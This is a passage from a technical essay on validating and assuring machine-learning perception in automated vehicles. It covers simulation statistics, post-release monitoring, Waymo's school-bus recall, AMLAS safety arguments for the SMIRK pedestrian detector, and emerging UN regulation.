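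A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in December 2025 agreed with the safety researcher Phil Koopman that it is normally wrong to assume the car and the roads stay the same. The contributor still finds the calculation useful as a best case. If a company's mileage is too low to support its claim even under that assumption, it is certainly too low under real conditions.

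### Getting more from fewer hours

The most obvious way to save time with a simulator is to run many copies at once. A thousand copies would simulate 15,000 hours of driving overnight. Random combinations of programmed objects, weather and behaviour can expose unexpected interactions, such as a running child at a particular angle, but they cannot produce an object that no one thought to model.

Simulation works better for measuring one part of the risk. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate how often a dangerous situation arises from how often the system misbehaves in it. Suppose a car meets a cone in its lane once in 100 hours. To stay within one ghost braking in 5,000 hours, it may brake for at most 2% of those cones. Showing that takes 149 encounters without an error. Collecting them would again take about 15,000 hours on the road, but only an afternoon in a simulator. The encounters have to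 differ in light, position and type of cone.

De Gelder and colleagues divided the work similarly in a case study that Putze and colleagues describe. They took the frequency of each type of scenario from recordings of experienced drivers on a set route, then used simulations to estimate controllability and severity. The simulations included two triggering conditions but did not account for how likely those conditions were to occur. Putze and colleagues consider the realism of the simulations debatable and note that the automated car also affects how often a scenario occurs.

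Scenario sampling can choose difficult cases more often than they occur in practice and correct for this afterwards. If a system fails in one encounter in 10,000, and all failures fall within the hardest 1% of encounters, observing ten failures would take about 100,000 ordinary runs but only about 1,000 hard ones. The team then divides the failure rate in the hard runs by 100 to estimate the overall rate. This estimate depends on identifying the hard cases correctly. If half of the failures happen in encounters that looked easy, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the team will not be able to detect the error from the results.

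None of these methods measures how much the team has yet to discover. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method from wartime codebreaking, does so indirectly. The probability that the next observation will be of a new type is roughly

$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{total number of observations}}$$

Suppose a team records 2,000 unusual events in 10,000 hours and sorts them into types, 40 of which have appeared only once. About 2% of future unusual events will then be of a new type, or about one every 250 hours. To meet the target for ghost braking, the car must avoid braking needlessly in at least 95% of these new events. This is demanding because nobody has tested the car on them.

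The estimate depends on how finely the team sorts events into types. If "object on road" is a single type, hardly any event will count as new. The estimate also covers only events that the recording system detected, so a pedestrian whom every sensor missed does not appear in the data.

Bayesian methods address another weakness of the basic formula, which treats the car as a complete unknown. As the mailing-list contributor points out, nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so it makes more sense to ask how much the driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose the true rate of ghost braking is either a good $10^{-5}$ per hour or $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which is just too high. A team that starts out 50% sure of the good rate needs about 15,500 hours without an event to become 95% sure, while a team that starts out 90% sure needs about 3,900.

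The shorter test is only as sound as the initial 90%. That figure has to come from the design, the analysis and the earlier tests, but an engineer's optimism could easily produce the same number. The example is also simplified, because a real system might have any rate. An assessor should ask for the result with a more pessimistic starting point.

### Monitoring after release

Since no team can finish this work before release, clause 13 of SOTIF covers what to observe in the field and how to evaluate and resolve the problems found. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, describes monitoring as a way to check the assumptions in the safety case and find what needs fixing.

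HORIBA MIRA distinguishes the ODD, which describes what the designers intended, from the *target operating domain*, which describes where people actually use the vehicle. The two can differ from the start or diverge later. For example, if electric scooters become common in a town, the software and its ODD stay the same, but the car now meets road users moving at speeds its developers may not have tested.

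Engineers use *safety performance indicators* to make monitoring systematic. Each is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim in the safety case, so the team knows which claim to doubt when the measurement crosses the threshold. If SMIRK were a real product, a useful indicator would be the share of people in work clothes whom the safety cage rejects. A count of collisions would be a poor indicator because it would take years to record enough of them to be meaningful.

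The threshold has to allow for chance variation. Suppose that, according to the safety case, a fleet should brake needlessly twice a month on average. Four or more such events would happen by chance in about one month in seven, so they are no cause for alarm. Seven or more would happen by chance less than once in 18 years.

Regulators provide a second channel. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA (2026) describes how a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later. But a crash-reporting rule does not collect near misses, which a company could learn from before anyone is hurt.

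### Approving a retrained model

When monitoring reveals a problem with a learned component, developers usually collect more data and retrain it. ISO/PAS 8800 covers this cycle, but someone still has to decide how much of the evidence for the old model applies to the new one.

Retraining can change every weight in the network, so the measured error rates no longer apply, but the hazard analysis, the acceptance criterion and the list of known scenarios normally remain valid. A team can recover part of the lost evidence by running the new model on recordings from earlier drives and examining every case where it disagrees with the old one. If the two models disagree on 50 of ten million images, people can look at all 50. This works well for a pedestrian detector, whose output does not alter the recording, but less well for software that decides how to drive, because other road users would have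 reacted differently to a different manoeuvre.

Companies also release new software to a few cars first. This catches frequent problems, but not rare ones. If 1% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week gets the new version, those cars will drive about one million miles in a year.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

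Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until the software of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the path.

In SOTIF terms, this is a functional insufficiency. No part had failed, and the car was following a rule its designers had deliberately given it. The gap was in the specification, which did not reliably rank staying stopped for a school bus above keeping out of the bus's way. The update had also made a previously safe scenario hazardous, as retraining a model can, though Waymo did not specify whether the new prediction method was a learned model.

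| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which is in wide use by mid-September |
| 22 September | First known event of this kind, which Waymo finds through field monitoring |
| 25 September – 14 November | Police or schools issue 12 citations |
| October | Waymo's engineers notice more frequent violations and identify the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
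| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |

The monitoring worked in that Waymo found an early event itself and recognised the pattern without a crash. No collision occurred, but the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the end of the rollout.

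Twelve citations in seven weeks is about one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a test would need about 3.6 million miles of representative driving for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and miles driven in the summer holidays would hardly count. A few hundred staged encounters with a stopped bus would have been a far more efficient way to look for the problem. School buses were a known scenario, but nobody foresaw how two sensible rules would interact after a change elsewhere in the software.

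Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This is a small-scale use of positive risk balance, but a car can be safer than the traffic around it and still endanger a child. A later incident shows how low that benchmark can be. On 12 January 2026, after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that six vehicles passed the bus, one of them Waymo's.

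That incident had a different cause. The car stopped and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. A test of the software alone would have recorded correct behaviour, since the car had stopped and asked. ISO's 2021 draft includes remote assistance in the scope of SOTIF where it can lead to a hazard, so the assistant is part of the system that needs validating.

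The Austin school district had already doubted the fix. According to School Bus Fleet, it told the regulator that five violations occurred after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo gave assurances about its software updates. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old version. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

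Two more recalls followed in 2026, both over ordinary road conditions. One concerned software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April, and the company made its first operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the other recall, in July, which concerned cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones.

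In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's school-bus fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

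Both statements can be true, but neither shows whether the fix worked. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months, and much more time has passed since the fix, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply. Citations also depend on whether a camera or a police officer was present, and few school buses run in summer. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it, and how many they passed.

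## Writing the safety argument and having it assessed

A safety case needs an argument as well as test results. The team has to state what the results are meant to show and why they show it, and then have someone outside the project look for weak points.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

AMLAS provides an argument template for each of its six stages, and the templates combine into a single safety argument. The top claim is that the component meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Below that claim, one half of the argument covers development and the other covers deployment.

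The development half begins with the requirements pattern, which contains the claims that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones and that the model meets them. The team has to justify the translation and list anything it leaves out. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of real-time targets, which a team can't fully test until the model runs on the intended hardware.

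For each ML safety requirement, the verification pattern then requires the team to provide test results, a formal proof or both, along with evidence that the verifiers worked independently of the developers. If the tests did not run on the target system, the team also has to show that the test platform is similar enough to it.

The data and learning patterns cover how the team built the model. The data claim is that all three data sets are sufficient, meaning that the data requirements were adequate and the data meet them. The learning claim combines the internal test results with reasons for the type of model, its settings and the development process.

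In the deployment half of the safety argument, the team argues that the component still meets its allocated requirements inside the complete system. Integration tests support part of this claim. The team must also show that the system will detect the component's expected errors and respond to them acceptably, and that the behaviour observed in use continues to meet the requirements. Hawkins and colleagues say that a complete safety case needs the claim about observed behaviour, but AMLAS does not develop it.

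### Why a piece of evidence deserves trust

Suppose two teams each build a pedestrian detector, and both detectors miss 3% of pedestrians in a test. The first team hid the test images from its developers, while the second let its developers tune the model on them. Only the first team's score is good evidence of how well its detector will detect new pedestrians.

An *assurance claim point* marks a part of the safety argument that the team has to give readers reason to trust. It appears in the diagram as a small black square and leads to a separate argument about confidence. Hawkins and colleagues took the idea from a 2011 paper on clear safety arguments. They use it at the claim that the model meets its ML safety requirements, where the data and learning patterns join the main argument.

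Keeping the two kinds of argument apart makes the main one short enough to follow, but it puts the doubts in a separate document, which a busy reader may skip.

### One branch of SMIRK's argument

The table follows SMIRK's argument from the top claim to the test result for missed pedestrians. The right-hand column gives the judgement a reader has to accept at each step.

| Claim | Support | Judgement |
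|---|---|---|
| The component meets its allocated requirements in the ODD | All the claims below | The hazard workshop led to the right requirements (assumption A1.1) |
| The ML safety requirements are a valid translation | Workshops between the partners and a formal inspection | The reviewers would have noticed a missing or badly worded requirement |
| Meeting the numerical limits amounts to identifying pedestrians | Limits adapted from earlier research | Missing 7% of images within 50 m is safe enough |
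| The component stays within the 7% limit | 2,927 misses in 92,592 images, or 3.2% | A single average over all images is the right measure |
| The verification data are sufficient | The verification log | Three simulated people can represent every pedestrian in the ODD |
| The testers were independent | A different firm ran the tests | Separate staff are enough, even with the same simulator and the same movements |

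Only the fourth row contains a measurement. Whether the miss rate is 3.2% or 6.9% matters only to a reader who accepts the judgement in the third row.

Borg and colleagues also had to justify relying on tests without a formal proof. They argue, fairly, that formal methods are less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5.

The published argument is less complete than the table suggests. The first of the six finished arguments only refers to the table of all the artefacts, and each of the other five is one sentence listing some of them. The verification argument lists the requirements, the verification data and the model, but not the test results or the verification log. The text just above it mentions both, so this is probably an editing slip, but an assessor who worked from the list would have no results to check.

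The branch for ghost braking has a more serious weakness. Its claim is that the component rejects input unlike the training data, and the evidence attached is a description of the safety cage, which does not show that the cage works. The project had test results for the cage and could have attached those.

### How an assessor attacks the argument

An assessor can begin with results that the team produced but left out of the safety argument. SMIRK's argument, for instance, does not mention that its safety cage made the system miss the road worker much more often. The assessor should therefore ask for all the results, not only those the team selected.

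Averages need the same treatment. SMIRK's average miss rate does not show the result for the road worker or for people partly outside the picture, for whom the safety cage raised the miss rate from 16% to 22%.

Assumptions are harder to spot because they may look like design decisions. According to SMIRK's deployment argument, the acceptable response to an anomaly is to avoid emergency braking and leave the car to the driver. That works if the detector has mistaken a cone for a person, but if the cage has wrongly rejected a real person, the same response results in the hazard of a missed pedestrian. The argument then depends on an attentive driver, and the project offers no evidence about how often drivers are attentive.

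In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues describe a model from a project by the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and Porsche. The model uses tyre noise, recorded by microphones in the wheel housings, to detect whether the road is dry. The dangerous error is to report a wet road as dry. There were too many combinations of tyres, road surfaces and other conditions to test, so experts decided which ones mattered. The team tested only the smallest and largest tyre sizes. This is reasonable if performance changes steadily between the two, and an assessor should ask how the experts know that it does.

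Testers can also overlook the same problems as the developers. Infotiv's engineers had not trained SMIRK's model, but they used images from the same simulator and the same definition of a miss. Neither group's images included an object that looks like a person. In the system tests, the paper's first three authors met and decided that the component had passed the tests of its two main ML requirements. One of them worked for Semcon, the firm that led the training.

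### The objection that safety cases invite confirmation bias

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

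Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe.

This objection applies to SMIRK to some extent, because Borg and colleagues closely examined the results for children but not those for the road worker in the same table. There is no sign of bad faith, since they published everything a critic needs. But a team whose stated goal was demonstrating a complete safety case had little reason to keep looking once the average result had passed.

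Defenders of safety cases have several replies. Haddon-Cave proposed keeping them but calling them "risk cases", so that authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. AMLAS asks teams to record their assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties, which a reviewer can then question. An independent reviewer also has less reason to want the case to succeed, although the Nimrod project had an independent adviser and its safety case still failed.

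A more demanding remedy is to write down *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false. For SMIRK's claim about missed pedestrians, one defeater would be "unless the component rejects people wearing clothes that don't appear in the training data". The team would have to disprove it, change the design or list it in the safety case as unresolved. They could have checked this one in an afternoon, because the data already existed. Defeaters cover only the doubts that somebody thinks of, and a team can choose ones that are easy to disprove, so an outsider should write some of them.

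The tyre-noise project is evidence that writing an argument can expose weaknesses as well as hide them. Burton and colleagues used their argument mainly to discuss and evaluate the approach within the team. An earlier version of the function had no special safety requirements, because other software limited what it could do. When the team wanted to loosen those limits, it found that some of its existing tests did not match what the new argument had to show, and it had to plan more tests. Burton and colleagues add that an unsupported assumption may force a team to restrict the function. A team can do this only if it writes the argument while it can still change the design. Leveson's objection is strongest for the Nimrod, which had been flying for decades before anyone wrote its safety case.

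### Whether reviewers agree, and what language models can do

Researchers have done little to measure whether two qualified reviewers of the same safety case reach the same verdict. Some have proposed calculating a confidence score for the whole argument to make verdicts more consistent. Graydon and Holloway found that these calculations can give implausible results, and advised against relying on them without further validation (*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, 2017).

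SMIRK is a single example, but the mismatch between its 1% and 3% limits on repeated misses remained after a formal inspection, workshops and journal peer review.

Language models can fill in argument patterns. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo on patterns written as formal rules. The models produced safety cases that followed the patterns, but they had trouble with some of the relationships between elements and performed worse than human experts. Current models are far stronger and would probably make fewer such mistakes. But filling in the pattern correctly was never the main difficulty, since a model given only SMIRK's summary figures could write a fluent argument for the 7% limit without mentioning the road worker.

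Using a model as a critic seems more promising, because a reviewer loses only a few minutes to a useless suggestion but may not notice a false claim in the safety case. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) asked language models to find defeaters for two systems. The models found known defeaters as well as plausible new ones.

### Who judges a safety case

The first person to assess a safety argument usually works for the company that wrote it. ISO 26262 allows this for functions rated ASIL D only if the assessor is independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority over release. An in-house assessor has access to the engineers and the raw data but also shares the company's interest in selling the car.

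Many companies also pay an outside certification body, such as one of the German TÜV firms, to check a process or product against a standard. The certificate is evidence for customers and courts, but it isn't permission to sell the vehicle. In Europe and many other places, that permission comes from a government approval authority, such as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which usually relies on a designated technical service for testing. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can act afterwards.

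ISO only recently published guidance on evaluating assurance arguments for AI. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the evaluation in about a page, and a later clause covers repeating it periodically while cars are in use.

### What the law requires

Safety cases are about to become a legal requirement for driverless cars in many countries. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the rules in two versions on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for national rules elsewhere.

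Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

The global version requires four things of a manufacturer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules:

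- a safety management system
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a documented safety case that the system can safely perform the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting after release

UN News (2026) adds that the safety management system must be audited and that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rules set no single performance figure to reach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely less on pass/fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring.

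The quality of the assessment therefore matters a great deal, but the assessment rules still have gaps. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions match no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A guidance document sent to the forum in November covers the structure of the safety case and the evidence it needs, GlobalAutoRegs reports, and is meant to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the rules consistently.

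Many countries can rely on one authority's judgement. Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive an approved vehicle, and the United Kingdom replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval. A weak assessment by that authority could therefore allow a car onto other countries' roads.

SOTIF (ISO 21448) has a limited role in these rules. The GlobalAutoRegs summary of the global regulation mentions no ISO standard. A Dutch proposal of October 2026 for managing AI refers to ISO 26262 and SOTIF, but it is not part of the regulation. The EU's rules for automated driving, Regulation 2022/1426, require an assessment of the manufacturer's safety concept and an audit of its safety management system. They also require the assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of SOTIF. Following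 SOTIF therefore helps a manufacturer prepare for the assessors' questions, but it does not by itself establish that the car is legal. AMLAS has no legal force either, though Paterson and colleagues say it has supported policy and industry guidance in defence, healthcare and the car industry.

The United States is moving more slowly. Its regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and lists the safety case as a possible chapter. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

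None of these rules would apply to SMIRK, even in a real car, because the driver stays in charge. Emergency brakes on passenger cars come under UN Regulation No. 152, which sets performance tests, including tests with a pedestrian target.

### SMIRK's reviewers and the fear of liability

No certification body or approval authority assessed SMIRK. Borg and colleagues evaluated the safety case through workshops and peer review at the journal that published their paper. Journal reviewers judge whether research is sound and new, but they are not responsible for a car's safety. The industry participants in the workshops came from the organisations that had built the system.

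Publishing the safety evidence was meant to make up for this. Anyone can trace the evidence through the public repository and challenge it, and readers can see the problem with the road worker only because Borg and colleagues published their tables. A carmaker's safety case is normally confidential, so only the few people allowed to read it can find such problems.

Liability made even this project difficult. The industrial partners were very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest legal responsibility, and Borg and colleagues warn that legal discussions can stop a research project. They therefore removed most of the information about which partner had done what, and stated that SMIRK is only for simulators and that users bear all the risk. They accept that this weakens the validity of their work. The missing information also makes independence harder to check, since an assessor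 needs to know who trained the model, who tested it and who approved the change from 1% to 3%.

A commercial project would face a similar problem between carmakers and suppliers. In an October 2026 paper, the United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) examined whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every car model, but they warned that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could be unclear.

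## How much the guidance leaves each project to decide

Neither SOTIF nor AMLAS gives a figure for judging whether SMIRK's 7% limit on missed pedestrians is strict enough. Borg and colleagues started their project partly because of this lack of detail. They write that standards such as SOTIF set out what a safety case must contain, but each organisation has to work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. AMLAS adds a process and argument patterns, but "the details must be chiseled out for each specific case". They raised this to argue for more open example systems, and they thought well of both documents at the end of the project.

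### What exactly is missing

The criticism contains three complaints:

- There are no thresholds. Neither document states what share of pedestrians a detector may miss.
- There are no prescribed methods. A team may choose any type of network and any way of recognising unfamiliar input.
- There is no rule for when the evidence is enough. A team could test its detector on three people or three thousand.

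Conventional software for critical aircraft functions does have a stopping rule. Engineers keep adding tests until the tests have exercised all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this fails for a neural network. Every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. ISO and York include no stopping rule because the old one doesn't work for neural networks and nobody has agreed on a replacement.

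York's researchers accept much of the criticism. Paterson and colleagues' open questions include how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties on safety grounds. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit ML. Willers and colleagues, in work on driving perception that Borg and colleagues cite, think it is still unclear how to conclude that a safety case covers a particular concern well enough.

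### Twelve decisions from the SMIRK project

The table shows what the guidance required at twelve points, what the SMIRK team chose and the ground it gave.

| Decision | What the guidance required | What the team chose | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pedestrians to find | A measurable performance limit | 93% within 80 m | An illustrative figure in AMLAS, then tests showing that SMIRK could reach it |
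| When the component must respond | Requirements that suit the system | Time to collision below 4 s | An earlier system, checked against braking distances |
| What counts as a correct detection | A measurable requirement | Overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5 | Discussion in the team, helped by pictures |
| Mix of people | Balanced data | 50% men, 37.5% women, 12.5% children | Swedish pedestrian deaths, with extra women to reduce bias |
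| Images without a pedestrian | Balanced data | 2% of the development data | Advice from the maker of YOLOv5, and experiments |
| Division of the data | Three separate sets | Different people and objects in each | Little variety in the simulated images |
| Type of detector | A suitable model, with reasons logged | YOLOv5s | The maker's figures for speed and accuracy, and a feasibility check |
| Verification method | Tests, formal proof or both | Tests only | Formal methods are less mature |
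| Groups scored separately | Test data that suit the intent of each requirement | Eight slices | Technical weaknesses and fairness |
| Unfamiliar input | A way to handle expected errors | Reject if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004 | Rejections roughly equalled the cylinder images in the tuning data |
| Range of that check | A way to handle expected errors | Off within 10 m | A comparison of four cut-offs |
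| Whole-system tests | A set of operational scenarios | 38 of 2,754 combinations | A plan to cover every pair of values |

Most of these reasons make reasonable engineering sense, but few are about safety. The four-second threshold rests on a calculation of what the car will do, and the mix of people draws on accident data. The other choices come from earlier examples, a software maker's advice, or what worked in experiments.

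The complaint about thresholds is partly right, because AMLAS could require each team to derive its limits from the vehicle-level risk and show the calculation. But no general document could have set SMIRK's miss rate, since the tolerable rate depends on the driver, the brakes and the road. Without a rule for deriving limits, teams can adopt a number meant only as an illustration, as happened with 0.93. The newer York paper could have the same effect, since its stop-sign example includes figures of 95% and 0.90 that teams could cite.

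The freedom to choose methods helped the SMIRK project somewhat and did little harm. The team tried three ways of cropping images for the anomaly detector and kept the best. It also considered the log-average miss rate, a more specialised measure for pedestrian detection, but rejected it as needlessly complex for scenes with one person.

The share of images without a pedestrian is a less successful example. Ultralytics, which makes YOLOv5, recommends up to 10% of such images and mentions that COCO, a collection of photographs, has 1%. But photographs contain far more natural negative examples than SMIRK's simulated scenes, so this advice was a poor guide to how many extra negative examples the network needed.

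The lack of a rule for sufficient evidence mattered most. AMLAS requires enough test data to verify the intent of each requirement, and Borg and colleagues judged that three simulated people were enough. An assessor might disagree, but could not cite a required minimum. Borg and colleagues did notice that the word "sufficient" is vague. It appeared in the data requirements that SMIRK adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues, and they replaced it with more specific wording, such as "the complete range" of environmental factors. The new wording is clearer about which conditions to cover, but still doesn't specify how many examples of each the data need.

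Two of SMIRK's weaknesses, the gaps in its development data and the use of a 3% limit in place of 1%, went against requirements that were already clear. More detailed guidance would not have prevented them unless somebody had also enforced it.

### Whether other AMLAS projects produce comparable evidence

The University of York and the Scottish space company Craft Prospect applied all of AMLAS to a satellite that looks for wildfires. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for an ML Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2022) describes the safety case. York's *Practical guidance* explains that the model runs on board the satellite and alerts go to emergency services on the ground. A second model maps burnt land for commercial users.

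The satellite has two main hazards, missing a fire and reporting one that does not exist. These correspond to SMIRK's missed pedestrian and ghost braking. Both teams follow AMLAS in tracing each hazard through requirements, data and tests, so someone who has read one safety case can follow the other. The acceptable error rates differ because a false fire alarm may waste a crew's time, while ghost braking can kill someone within seconds.

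The healthcare projects had more trouble at the start of the process. One was the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Paterson and colleagues, summarising work by Festor and colleagues, report that the first two AMLAS stages, scoping and requirements, were a significant challenge because the illness and the hospital setting are uncertain. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment before they could write requirements for the model, whereas SMIRK's team already knew that hitting a pedestrian was unsafe.

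A prostate cancer system shows that some decisions have to stay open after release. During deployment, users found hazards the designers had missed, and the team reopened its hazard analysis. One hazard was a correct positive classification with too little marked on the tissue map, which counted as right even though it could mislead a doctor. SMIRK had the opposite problem, because its badly fitting boxes counted as detection errors even when braking would have been the right response.

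York's 2025 paper describes an illustrative stop-sign detector in enough detail to compare with SMIRK. Both must meet the AMLAS property of balance, but balance means something different in each. The mix of people in SMIRK's data roughly follows the pattern of pedestrian deaths. The stop-sign example requires the same number of images for every sign in the highway code, regardless of how dangerous it would be to misread that sign.

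In the example, the data contain too few of some signs that warn of wild animals, so the team balances the data by merging these signs into one class. This may be sensible, since a driver slows down for a deer much as for a horse. But the team meets the requirement by changing what it counts, and an assessor who saw only the final totals would not know that the signs had been merged.

The measures of performance are also hard to compare. SMIRK's main requirement is to detect the person in 93% of images within 80 metres, while York's stop-sign model must reach a mean average precision of 0.90. SMIRK's published tables also include average precision. With the safety cage in place, images of the road worker score 0.974, well above the stop-sign requirement, although SMIRK missed him in about 8.5% of images at close range. A stop-sign detector that reached 0.90 by finding 90% of the signs, with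 no false reports, would fail SMIRK's 93% requirement.

So AMLAS projects produce comparable arguments but not comparable results. There are also few such projects. SMIRK is, as far as Borg and colleagues know, the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who did not write it. York's own page, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describes use by industries across the globe but gives no number of users. The one user it quotes, Murray Ireland of Craft Prospect, co-wrote the wildfire safety case.

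Hans-Martin Heyn, Eric Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners outside these projects who develop ML models for critical uses in the car and telecommunications industries. Their 2023 paper, *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors for Safety Critical ML Applications*, identified 17 underlying challenges. The interviews show that some commercial developers also struggle to specify data, but not how many do or whether a more detailed standard would help.

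### The case for leaving details open

Defenders of open-ended guidance point out that goals last longer than techniques, which is a good reason not to prescribe methods. A standard can take many years to write, and a 2021 list of approved detectors, or of approved ways to recognise unfamiliar input, would now include outdated ones.

Change in machine-learning techniques is a much weaker reason to leave out rules about evidence, because the statistics of sampling stay the same when networks improve. Suppose a detector either detects a given person reliably or always misses them, and a team wants to be 95% confident that it misses no more than 7% of people. By the formula that gave 368 rainy drives, the team has to test at least 42 people chosen at random, and the detector must detect them all. The calculation would be the same for YOLOv5, its successors or a radar with no machine learning.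 AMLAS could require such a calculation without naming any technique. The team would still have to decide what to sample (people, places or days), but an assessor could see the choice and dispute it.

Another defence of leaving these decisions to each project is that risk depends on the use. Paterson and colleagues stress that a safety claim holds only for a particular system, role and environment. A miss rate that is acceptable in an X-ray program when a clinician checks every image could be disastrous in a self-driving car. General guidance such as AMLAS therefore cannot set one number for every use.

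Many products have the same use, but they are hard to compare when each project chooses its own measures. Suppose two suppliers offer a carmaker a pedestrian detector for the same brake on the same roads. One reports the share of images in which its detector finds the pedestrian, and the other reports mean average precision on its own test data. Both may have followed AMLAS, but the carmaker cannot tell which detector is safer. An industry could agree on definitions and shared tests for one function without setting limits for any other. UN Regulation No. 152 already does something similar for complete emergency braking systems.

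The third defence is that fixed checklists encourage people to comply without thinking about safety. The Nimrod safety case shows what can happen when safety work becomes a paperwork exercise. A numerical limit can also become a target, so that a team stops looking for problems once its average result meets the limit.

SMIRK suggests that open-ended guidance carries the same danger. The team produced all 34 artefacts and met the limits it had set, but its safety case did not mention the high miss rate for the road worker. A team that sets its own limits can also set them where it expects to pass. Discretion works best when a competent outsider examines how the team used it, but the outsider needs something to compare it with. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue that gaps in assurance must be closed before AI-based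 systems can reach the integrity expected of conventional safety-critical ones. They propose extending conventional assurance within one framework, but expect this to only partly reduce the gaps.

Together, these defences justify leaving methods open and letting the limits vary with the use, but they do not explain why a team may omit its confidence level, count thousands of images of one person as independent evidence, or report an average without each group's results.

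### What newer general documents add

ISO/PAS 8800 still leaves specific methods and numerical limits to the project, though the later parts of ISO's planned series may go further.

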